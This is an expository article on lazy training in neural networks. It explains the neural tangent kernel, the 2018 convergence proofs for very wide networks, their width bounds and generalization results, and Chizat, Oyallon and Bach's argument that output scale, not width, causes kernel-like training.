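# Chizat, Oyallon and Bach's critique of lazy training: do kernel-regime guarantees explain practical deep learning?

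## Gradient descent, kernels and linearized networks

In lazy training, a neural network fits its training data while its parameters hardly move from their random starting values. In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, brings very wide networks to zero training error. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) replied in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the networks in these proofs behave like linear models with fixed features. They traced this behaviour to a choice of scale, often implicit, and in an expanded 2019 version they measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when training is lazy. The dispute is about whether such proofs explain why the networks used in practice work so well.

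### Networks, training loss and test error

A neural network is a function f(w, x). The input x is a list of numbers, for instance the pixel values of a photograph. The parameters w, also called weights, are a usually much longer list of adjustable numbers, and the output is a prediction, say a score for "cat". A small network with one hidden layer of m neurons looks like this:

f(w, x) = a₁ max(b₁·x, 0) + … + aₘ max(bₘ·x, 0)

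Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), and multiplies the result by its own output weight. The number of neurons, m, is the width of the layer. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next.

Training means choosing w so that the network matches n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ. A common measure of the mismatch is the square loss,

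L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The training loss is the network's average error on the training examples. Users care about the test error, which is the error on new inputs from the same source, and a network that keeps it low generalizes well. Nobody can compute the average error over every input the source might produce, so training uses the average over the training examples instead.

Training error can be a poor stand-in for test error. An over-parameterized network has enough parameters to fit any labels on its training set, even meaningless ones. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) discusses a two-class problem in which coin flips replace the labels of 80 per cent of the examples. No classifier can then have an error rate below 40 per cent on new examples scrambled in the same way, but a flexible enough one still reaches zero error on the training set. In the experiments Belkin describes,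 some standard methods reached zero training error and also came close to the best possible test error. A perfect fit therefore need not be harmful, but a theorem that guarantees only zero training loss doesn't establish how low the test error will be.

### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Gradient descent starts from some w₀, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill by replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss and η is the learning rate. Most people use the stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

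Theorists often prefer the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient flow, in which the parameters follow the differential equation

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Along this path the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², so it never increases. Chizat and colleagues treat gradient flow as an approximation to both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent when the steps are small enough. The approximation may not hold for the large steps that sometimes work best in practice.

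The loss keeps falling until the gradient vanishes, which might happen at a point that is not a global minimum. For a convex loss (one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points), any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. Network losses are not convex, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the model uv − 1, which has no input, is trained to output 1, so that the loss is ½(uv − 2)². The loss is zero at u = v = √2 and at u = v = −√2, but it equals 2 at the origin, halfway between them, so it is not convex. The gradient also vanishes at the origin, so gradient flow that starts exactly there never leaves. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls if u and v move away from it in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions.

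The loss surfaces of real networks have many saddles, along with plateaus and local minima, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) cites results from the late 1980s showing that finding the weights with the lowest training loss is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every instance. The problem remains NP-hard even when the number of input coordinates is fixed, according to *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023).

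Yet people routinely train networks to near-zero training loss. A theorem that explains this must rule out the cases where gradient descent fails, and the 2018 proofs did so by assuming that the networks were very wide.

### Kernel regression

There is an older family of predictors for which none of this trouble arises. Choose, before seeing any labels, a feature map φ that turns each input x into a list of numbers φ(x), and predict with a weighted sum θ·φ(x). If x is a single number and φ(x) = (1, x, x²), for example, the predictor is a parabola. It bends as x varies, but it is linear in the weights θ, and θ is all that training changes. The square loss

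½ Σᵢ (θ·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

is then a sum of squares of linear functions of θ, and any such sum is convex. Its graph is a bowl, with a flat valley floor if there are more features than examples. Gradient flow has nowhere to get stuck.

The word "kernel" comes from a second fact. Every gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the training features φ(xᵢ), so gradient flow from θ = 0 can only ever build θ out of those vectors. The trained predictor therefore has the form

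f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with K(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x')

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are in terms of the features. The prediction at a new input is a sum of its similarities to the training inputs, weighted by learned coefficients c. If **K** is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs, matching every label means solving **K**c = y, which gives c = **K**⁻¹y when **K** is invertible. The corresponding θ has the smallest norm of all θ that fit the data.

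The speed of training also has an explicit formula. Let r be the vector of remaining errors yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Under gradient flow, dr/dt = −**K**r, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). If every eigenvalue is positive, the training loss goes to zero exponentially fast. The rate in practice depends on the conditioning of the kernel, which is the spread between its largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001, the second part of the error takes a thousand times as long to fade as the first, so most of it remains if training stops early.

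### The linearized model and the tangent kernel

A network is not a weighted sum of fixed features. Close to its starting point, though, it nearly is one. The linearized model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters:

f̄(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f means the gradient with respect to w, with x held constant. Now write θ for the displacement w − w₀ and φ(x) for ∇f(w₀, x). The error on an example becomes

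f̄(w, x) − y = θ·φ(x) − (y − f(w₀, x))

which is exactly the error in kernel regression, with the starting output subtracted from the label. So training the linearized model with square loss is kernel regression, and its kernel is

K(x, x') = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x')

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much training on an input x' changes the prediction at another input x. If the network's output has similar gradients with respect to the parameters at both inputs, a small parameter change that raises the output at one also raises it at the other.

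Both Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, solve the training equation in closed form. With X for the training inputs and unlimited training time, the result is

f̄(x) = f(w₀, x) + K(x, X) **K**⁻¹ (y − f(w₀, X))

The prediction is the network's initial output plus a kernel-regression correction. One can compute it by inverting a large matrix instead of running gradient descent. Golikov and colleagues consider this direct computation feasible up to about ten thousand examples, and infeasible from around a hundred thousand without major optimizations.

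The full network obeys nearly the same equation. The chain rule gives, for any differentiable model under gradient flow on the square loss,

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at the current parameters instead of the initial ones. Linearizing amounts to freezing Kₜ at its starting value. Much of the dispute comes down to how far Kₜ drifts in real training, and whether the drift does useful work.

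Belkin shows that within a distance R of the starting parameters, a network and its linearization differ by at most R²/2 times the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in that region. As expected, any smooth model is therefore close to its linearization early in training. Chizat and colleagues reserve the word "lazy" for the less expected case in which the two training paths stay close until the algorithm stops. Infinite width is one way to produce this case. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training under the usual scaling.

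### A small case by hand

Return to uv − 1 and start it at u = v = 1, where its output is 0. The derivative with respect to u is v, and the derivative with respect to v is u, so the gradient at the start is (1, 1). With no input to vary, the tangent kernel is a single number, the gradient's product with itself: u² + v², which equals 2. The linearized model is

0 + 1·(u − 1) + 1·(v − 1) = u + v − 2

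Suppose this linearized model is trained to output 1. Its loss is ½(u + v − 3)², which is convex and equals zero everywhere on the line u + v = 3. Kernel regression selects the point on this line nearest to the start. The table **K** is the single number 2 and the target is 1, so c = ½, and the parameters move by ½·(1, 1) to u = v = 1.5. More generally, *Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, describes how gradient flow on an over-parameterized linearized model ends at the zero-loss parameters closest to w₀.

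How good was the approximation? The difference between the two models is

(uv − 1) − (u + v − 2) = (u − 1)(v − 1)

| u = v | uv − 1 | u + v − 2 | tangent kernel u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 4.5 |

After each parameter moves by 0.1, the linearization is off by 0.01. At u = v = 1.5, the linearized model reaches its target, but the real model overshoots it by 0.25 and its tangent kernel has more than doubled. The curvature is 1 everywhere, and Belkin's bound gives exactly these two errors. Linearization works for this model if a small change in the parameters is enough to reach the target. The size of the change needed depends on the model's scale, which is where Chizat and colleagues' argument begins.

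### Linear in the parameters, not in the input

"Linearized network" is an unfortunate phrase, because it suggests something that can only draw straight lines through data. The toy model hides the issue, having no input, but it is easy to put one back. Take a single neuron, u·max(vx, 0), and subtract its starting output max(x, 0). At x = 1, with v positive, this is uv − 1 again. Its linearization around u = v = 1 is

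(u + v − 2)·max(x, 0)

This is a plane as a function of u and v, but it keeps the original neuron's kink at zero as a function of x. A wide network starts with many neurons whose kinks lie in different places, and its linearization can combine them into very complicated functions. Chizat and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that the features ∇f(w₀, x) usually depend non-linearly on x and that a large network may have far more of them than input coordinates.

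Linearized networks are easy to confuse with deep linear networks, which make the opposite simplification. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) discusses both. Deep linear networks drop the ReLU and multiply weights together. A model like uv·x is linear in x but non-linear in its parameters, so its training problem is still non-convex.

A linearized network cannot learn features. Its architecture and random initial weights fix the features before training, which only determines how to weight them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Belkin thought the link between wide networks and kernels added to the evidence that "understanding kernel learning is a key to deep learning", though he acknowledged that it was not yet clear whether this link could explain generalization. Halverson, discussing the same frozen kernel five years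 later, tells his students, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Simon and colleagues credit linearized models with reproducing several real phenomena, including the regular decrease in error as models and datasets grow, but they add that these models often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

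## The convergence proofs of 2018 and what they guarantee

Linearized models are easy to train, and between June and November 2018 several groups proved that a very wide network behaves almost like its linearization. The network's tangent kernel stays close to its initial value throughout training, and gradient descent reaches zero training loss much as it does in kernel regression.

### A constant kernel at infinite width

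Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks, where each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer. A finite network's tangent kernel depends on its random starting weights. As the layers grow wider, the randomness averages out and the kernel approaches a fixed function of its two inputs, which depends only on the depth, the non-linearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel stays constant during training. Each hidden neuron's activity changes less as its layer widens, but the combined change across the layer remains substantial.

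The theorem does not yet prove that training succeeds, because it covers any fixed length of training time but not training to convergence. It also takes the layers to infinite width one after another, and it assumes a non-linearity with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. Jacot and colleagues doubted that this restriction was strictly necessary, and they used ReLUs in their own experiments. In one experiment, the kernel of a four-layer network grew noticeably over 200 steps of gradient descent at width 500 but stayed almost the same at width 10,000.

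They also computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. So even at infinite width, where the theory is exact, the error along the second eigenvector shrinks about 42 times more slowly than the error along the first.

### The two-layer proof

Finite networks need a different argument, whose central idea comes from Li and Liang (2018), *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. A ReLU neuron is on for a given input if its weighted sum is positive, and off otherwise. If no neuron ever switched between on and off for any training input, a two-layer network with fixed output weights would be exactly linear in its first-layer weights. Li and Liang observed that the more neurons a network has, the less likely any one of them is to switch within a fixed number of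 steps. But the width they require grows as the target error shrinks, so the theorem does not guarantee zero training loss at any finite width.

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, removed that dependence. Their network is

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0)

The entries of each first-layer weight vector wᵣ start as independent standard normal draws, and each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random. Training with the square loss changes only the wᵣ, though a variant of the theorem covers training both layers. All inputs have Euclidean norm 1, and the labels are bounded in absolute value by a constant.

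The derivative of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the neuron is on for x, and zero if it is off. So the tangent kernel between two training inputs has a simple form:

Kₜ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (share of neurons that are on for both inputs at time t)

With infinitely many neurons, the share active on both of two inputs at the start of training is (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle between the inputs. **K**∞ is the resulting n-by-n matrix, and λ₀ is its smallest eigenvalue. Du, Zhai and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets. They then have to show that the eigenvalue stays positive in a finite network during training.

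At initialization, the finite network's kernel matrix differs from **K**∞ only by sampling error. If m is at least of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of the finite network's matrix is at least ¾λ₀ with probability at least 1 − δ.

If no weight vector has moved farther than some small distance R, a neuron can have switched between active and inactive on input xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started within R of zero. That product starts as a standard normal number, so the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. Few neurons therefore switch, and the kernel matrix changes little. If R is a small enough multiple of δλ₀/n², the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

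As long as it does, the loss falls exponentially. The vector of errors r obeys dr/dt = −**K**ₜr, where **K**ₜ is the kernel matrix at time t, so

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 r·**K**ₜr ≤ −λ₀‖r‖²

and therefore ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖r(0)‖².

Small errors produce small gradients. Each weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)·‖r(t)‖, and because ‖r(t)‖ decays exponentially, the distance it covers is limited even if training never stops. Adding up the speed over all time gives a total movement of at most

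2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀√m)

(The published lemma leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect the order of the result.)

So far the argument is circular, because keeping the weights close to their start requires the eigenvalue to stay bounded away from zero, which in turn requires the weights to stay close. A large width m removes the circularity, since the total movement shrinks like 1/√m while R does not depend on m. Let m be large enough that the total movement comes out below R. If some weight vector still reached distance R from its start, every step above would have been valid until the moment it first did so. The vector would therefore have moved less than R, which is a contradiction. So no weight vector ever gets that far, and the loss goes to zero.

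The starting error ‖r(0)‖² is of order n/δ. Putting this into the condition and solving for m gives the width in the theorem:

m ≥ C n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

for some unspecified constant C. The same width is enough for ordinary gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n². Each step then multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − ηλ₀/2.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has n = 50,000 training images, so n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The other factors make the required width even larger. Every diagonal entry of **K**∞ is ½, so its eigenvalues average ½ and λ₀ cannot exceed ½. If even one pair of images has directions that differ by one degree, λ₀ falls below 0.003, which multiplies the width by more than 10¹⁰. For comparison, Du, Zhai and colleagues' own example of heavy over-parameterization, the Wide ResNet image classifier, has about 100 parameters per training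 example, which would be five million on CIFAR-10.

The theorem proves that this width is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Far narrower networks reach zero training loss, so the figure partly reflects how loose the proof is. Du, Zhai and colleagues had used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected others to improve the bound. They offered only a "theoretical justification on why randomly initialized gradient descent can achieve zero training loss" and made no claim about new inputs. Their experiments tested the mechanism on 1,000 random points with random labels. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched and the weights moved less.

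### Deep networks

Three groups extended the result to deep networks in November 2018. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the two-layer argument to the kernel matrix of a network with H layers. They pointed out that Jacot and colleagues had not shown that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, and they presented their theorem as an extension to finite width, discrete gradient steps and convergence to zero loss. They assumed smooth non-linearities such as softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU. Ignoring data-dependent factors, the required width is n⁴·2^O(H) for a plain network, which is exponential in depth, and n⁴H² for a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

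Du, Lee and colleagues argued that the gap between these two widths demonstrates why residual connections help. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, disagreed, because their bounds for ReLU networks are polynomial in depth with or without residual connections. The exponential gap is only between two upper bounds, and it apparently came from the proof technique.

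Allen-Zhu and colleagues analyzed the loss surface instead of the predictions. They proved that within a small distance of the random start, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region has no saddle points. Gradient descent and its stochastic version both reach zero loss before leaving it. The only assumption about the data is that any two training inputs are at least a minimum distance apart. The theorem also extends to other losses and to convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images.

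The theorem again requires very wide networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not work out their exponents, but Du, Lee and colleagues put the required width at n³⁰H³⁰ or more, and for CIFAR-10 n³⁰ alone is about 10¹⁴¹. Allen-Zhu and colleagues conceded that their polynomials were "quite large and might not be directly applicable to practical regime", and attributed this to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink. They also acknowledged that practical training often leaves the region their theorem covers. When they plotted the loss surface along real training runs on CIFAR-10, the gradient was still large and led downhill. This is useful evidence about practical networks, but it is a measurement that the theorem does not explain.

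Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, studied binary classification under a weaker data assumption, which requires two inputs to lie apart only if their labels differ. This is more realistic, since a dataset may contain near-identical images of the same cat. Their step size for gradient descent is of order 1/(n³L⁹m) for L hidden layers. With 50,000 examples and ten hidden layers, that is below 10⁻²³ even before dividing by m, and nobody trains with steps that small.

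These theorems all concern the final loss. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described the whole course of training. If the learning rate is below a certain threshold, a sufficiently wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√width of its linearized model throughout training. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and measured how much the weights and kernel changed. The relative change in the weights shrank like 1/√width in the first and last layers and like 1/width in the middle layers. The change in the kernel shrank roughly like 1/width, faster than the theoretical bound of 1/√width.

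Chizat and colleagues' note was out by then, and Lee and colleagues mention its suggestion that such networks may be too simple to represent realistic ones. They respond with experiments in which linearized models closely tracked the training of several finite networks, including a wide residual network.

### Cutting the width

Later authors acknowledged the gap between these widths and those used in practice, and greatly reduced it. For two-layer ReLU networks with square loss, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) lowers the requirement from n⁶ to n²/λ², where λ is again a lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had earlier shown that gradient descent converges once the square root of the number of parameters exceeds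 n. For CIFAR-10, that means 2.5 billion parameters. Each image has 3,072 input values, so a single hidden layer would need about 800,000 neurons, which is large but no longer absurd.

*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) states that a width of order 1/λ² is enough for the guarantee with a constant step size, with no explicit dependence on n. The number of examples still matters, because adding an example to a kernel matrix can lower its smallest eigenvalue, λ, but never raise it.

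Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, switched to two-class problems with the logistic loss, where a network has to put each output on the correct side of zero instead of matching a number. They replaced the smallest eigenvalue with a margin γ. Roughly, γ measures how far on the correct side every training example lies when the best bounded combination of the infinite-width kernel's features separates the classes. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The required width then grows only with ln(n/δ) and the square of ln(1/ε), where ε is the target error.

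The width also grows like 1/γ⁸, so it depends on how difficult the data is. For random labels, γ can be as small as order 1/√n, which makes 1/γ⁸ of order n⁴. For a noisy version of the "exclusive or" function, an artificial dataset with a strong link between inputs and labels, Ji and Telgarsky show that γ is at least of order 1/ln n. The small widths are therefore for labels that the frozen features already separate well. With n = 50,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, their explicit constants give a width of about 9 × 10⁶/γ⁸, which is at least 2.3 billion neurons because the margin γ cannot exceed ½.

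| Result | Setting | Required width | With n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, square loss | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | one smooth hidden layer, square loss | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* | two-layer ReLU, square loss | n²/λ² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, logistic loss, margin γ | ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε), times 1/γ⁸ | at least 2.3 × 10⁹ |

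The last column omits unknown constants and data-dependent factors, except in Ji and Telgarsky's row, which includes their constants and uses the most favourable margin. The comparison therefore puts their result at a disadvantage, even though the width it requires barely grows with n.

Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on a special property of two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights, namely that doubling the first-layer weights doubles the output. In a deep network with L trained layers and no bias terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^L. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) mentions a 2021 proof that also reached polylogarithmic width by assuming a margin. Ji and Telgarsky's result still applies to lazy training. They prove that each neuron moves by at most a multiple of 1/√m, and their test-error result depends on that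 bound.

Other papers study whether every layer has to be wide. For deep ReLU networks, *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) notes that a direct argument needs widths of order n⁴ in all layers even to control the smallest eigenvalue at initialization. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reduces the required width to order n/λ₁, up to logarithms, where λ₁ is another data-dependent eigenvalue. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) proves convergence for deep ReLU networks with linear widths, and cites a 2020 theorem for networks with one wide layer followed by a pyramid of narrower ones.

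*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) does not rely on lazy training at all. One block near the output must be wider than Nd (roughly, the number of examples times their dimension), and the other layers can have any width. The theorem guarantees only that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. A separate result shows that exact stationary points are global minima except on a special "bad set", but this does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. The tangent-kernel proofs do guarantee this, by keeping the weights near their initial values.

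### Training error and test error

All of the convergence theorems hold even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so any statement about test error requires an assumption that links the two.

Li and Liang assumed that each class in the data consists of several clusters, such as the different ways of writing the digit 1, and that clusters from different classes lie far apart compared with their own diameters. They proved that, under this assumption, stochastic gradient descent reaches a small test error, even though the same network could fit arbitrary labels. The number of examples it needs depends on the number of clusters and their separation, not on the input dimension.

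Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found a condition that anyone can check on the training data before training. They started from the distance the weights travel. The parameter vector that kernel regression finds has squared length y·**K**⁻¹y. Arora and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights moves almost exactly this far. Networks within a distance B of their start have a limited ability to fit noise: on average, the best of them achieves a correlation of only about B/√(2n) with coin-flip labels. A standard theorem turns this into a bound on test loss:

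test loss ≤ √(2 y·**K**∞⁻¹y / n) + a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does. The width m does not appear in the bound, but the theorem requires m to exceed a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.

To see what the bound measures, split y along the eigenvectors vᵢ of **K**∞:

y·**K**∞⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ

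The sum is small when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Coin-flip labels spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, and since the average eigenvalue is ½, the sum is at least 2n on average. The main term is then about 2 or more, which is useless as a bound on a loss that never exceeds 1. This is expected, because coin flips can't be predicted. If the label is a linear function β·x with β of length 1, Arora and colleagues show that the sum is at most 9, so with 50,000 examples the main term is at most about 0.019. They prove similar results for polynomials with terms of even degree, and for sums of such functions.

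They also tried the measure on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The top eigenvectors aligned with the true labels but not with random ones. As they replaced more labels with random ones, the measure and the test error rose nearly together. The same alignment explains why networks fit true labels faster than random ones, because errors shrink fastest along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that Cao and Gu extended the bound to deeper networks, which added a factor equal to the depth.

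Ji and Telgarsky's margin gives a test-error bound too, with a main term of

16 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ²√n)

For n = 50,000 the bound exceeds 1 for all ε, δ and γ, so it guarantees nothing on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. It is useful for its rate, since the error must fall roughly like 1/√n as the data grow, provided the margin does not shrink much.

Both of these bounds depend on the labels only through the infinite-width kernel and its features. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, whose theorems do not cover test error, stated that a network in their regime "simulates" its tangent kernel and so generalizes at least as well as the kernel. If the two make nearly the same predictions, the network also cannot do much better than the kernel.

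## December 2018: laziness as an effect of scale

In *A Note on Lazy Training in Supervised Differentiable Programming*, dated 20 December 2018, Chizat and Bach (2018) argued that the scale of a network's output, more than its number of neurons, keeps the network close to its linearization. The convergence proofs had seemed to show that width turns a network into a kernel method, but Chizat and Bach pointed out that each proof also fixes, more or less implicitly, how large the output is for weights of a given size. Almost any smooth model whose initial output is close to zero will train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α, even if the model has only two parameters. Oyallon joined them for the longer version, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2019 and added a sharper criterion for laziness and two more theorems.

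### The laziness criterion

h(w) is the list of the model's outputs on the training inputs, and y* is the list of labels. Dh is the matrix of first derivatives of h, with one row per training example, and its norm ‖Dh‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ‖Dh‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix **K**. Similarly, ‖D²h‖ measures the second derivatives, or how sharply the model curves.

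The 2018 note in effect compares two distances. The first is how far the linearized model's parameters must move to take its outputs from h(w₀) to the labels y*, which is roughly ‖h(w₀) − y*‖/‖Dh‖. The second is how far the parameters can move before the linearization fails, which is roughly ‖Dh‖/‖D²h‖, because moving that far changes Dh by about its own size. Training is lazy if the first distance is much smaller than the second.

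Chizat and colleagues reached the same ratio in 2019 by looking at a single gradient step. Let F(w) be the training loss and η the step size. One step lowers the loss by a relative amount of about

η‖∇F(w₀)‖² / F(w₀)

and changes the model's derivative by a relative amount of at most about

η‖∇F(w₀)‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖

In lazy training the loss falls a lot while the derivative hardly changes, so the second quantity must be much smaller than the first. The step size cancels. With the square loss, F is ½‖h(w₀) − y*‖², and the gradient has norm of about ‖Dh(w₀)‖·‖h(w₀) − y*‖. Substituting these and dropping a factor of ½ gives the condition

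κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

This is a rule of thumb, because it uses only the starting point and the gradient formula holds only when the error lies in the direction to which the outputs are most sensitive. In Jacot and colleagues' MNIST example, the kernel's second eigenvalue was 42 times smaller than its first. An error along the second eigenvector therefore produces a gradient about 6.5 times (the square root of 42) smaller than the formula gives, and κ is too optimistic by the same factor.

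### Scaling the output

Multiplying the model by α multiplies both its first and its second derivatives by α. In κ, one factor of α on top meets two below, which leaves

κ = (1/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

So if the initial error stays bounded as α grows, κ shrinks like 1/α.

The two-parameter model from earlier shows this exactly when its output is α(uv − 1), its target is 1, and it starts at u = v = 1 as before. The starting output is 0 for every α, so the starting error is always 1. The curvature of uv − 1 is 1 and its squared gradient is 2, so κ = 1/(2α). Training ends when uv = 1 + 1/α, with u and v still equal by symmetry.

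| α | κ | final u = v | final u = v in the linearized model | rise in u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41421 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.04881 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 1% |

The last column shows the tangent kernel of uv − 1, without the constant factor α² that the scaling adds. At α = 1, this kernel doubles from 2 to 4. At α = 100, with the same number of neurons, it rises only from 2 to 2.02, and the model is nearly indistinguishable from its linearization.

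The starting output of zero matters a great deal. Suppose the model were α·uv, without the −1. At α = 100, its output would start at 100, and training would have to shrink u and v from 1 to 0.1 to reach the target of 1. The kernel would fall from 2 to 0.02. The formula then gives a κ of about ½ however large α is, because the initial error grows with α.

Chizat and colleagues therefore work with centred models, whose initial output is zero. Subtracting a model's initial output centres it, as the −1 does above. Chizat and Bach also describe a "doubling trick", which copies every neuron in the last hidden layer, keeping its incoming weights and flipping the sign of its output weight. Each pair's outputs cancel at the start, but their contributions to the tangent kernel add up because the two neurons have separate parameters and the sign appears twice in the product of gradients.

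In practice few people write a factor α in front of their network, but large initial weights have the same effect. A model is q-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by λ multiplies its output by λ^q. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms is 2-homogeneous when both layers are trainable. Each differentiation lowers the power of λ by one, so the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² changes by the factor λ^(q−2)/λ^(2q−2), or λ^(−q). Starting with weights λ times larger is therefore equivalent to setting α = λ^q. For q = 2 and centred outputs, weights ten times larger make κ a hundred times smaller. When the toy model uv − 100 starts at u = v = 10, again with target 1, the weights end at 10.05 and the kernel rises from 200 to 202, the same 1 per cent as at α = 100.

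### Two-layer networks and the choice between 1/√m and 1/m

Width comes in through the factor that people put in front of a sum over neurons. Chizat and colleagues consider models of the form

f(w, x) = α(m) · (φ(θ₁, x) + … + φ(θₘ, x))

where θᵢ holds the weights of neuron i, φ is smooth, and the scale α(m) may depend on the width m. The neurons start as independent random draws whose outputs average zero. Up to constants, each part of κ then depends on the width in a simple way.

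The initial output is a sum of m independent terms of random sign, which largely cancel, so it grows only like √m·α(m). The squared derivative ‖Dh‖² adds up a contribution of order α(m)² from every neuron, for a total of m·α(m)². The second derivatives behave differently. Because no two neurons share a parameter, the matrix of second derivatives splits into separate blocks, one per neuron, and its norm is that of the largest block. It stays of order α(m) however many neurons there are. With labels of order 1, κ is therefore at most of order

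(1 + √m·α(m)) · α(m) / (m·α(m)²) = 1/(m·α(m)) + 1/√m

So widening the network leads to laziness whenever m·α(m) grows without bound. Du, Zhai and colleagues' network has α(m) = 1/√m, which makes both terms 1/√m. κ is then about 0.02 with 10,000 neurons and about 0.002 with a million. Li and Liang's formula has no such factor, but they draw initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√m, and Chizat and Bach note that this amounts to the same scale.

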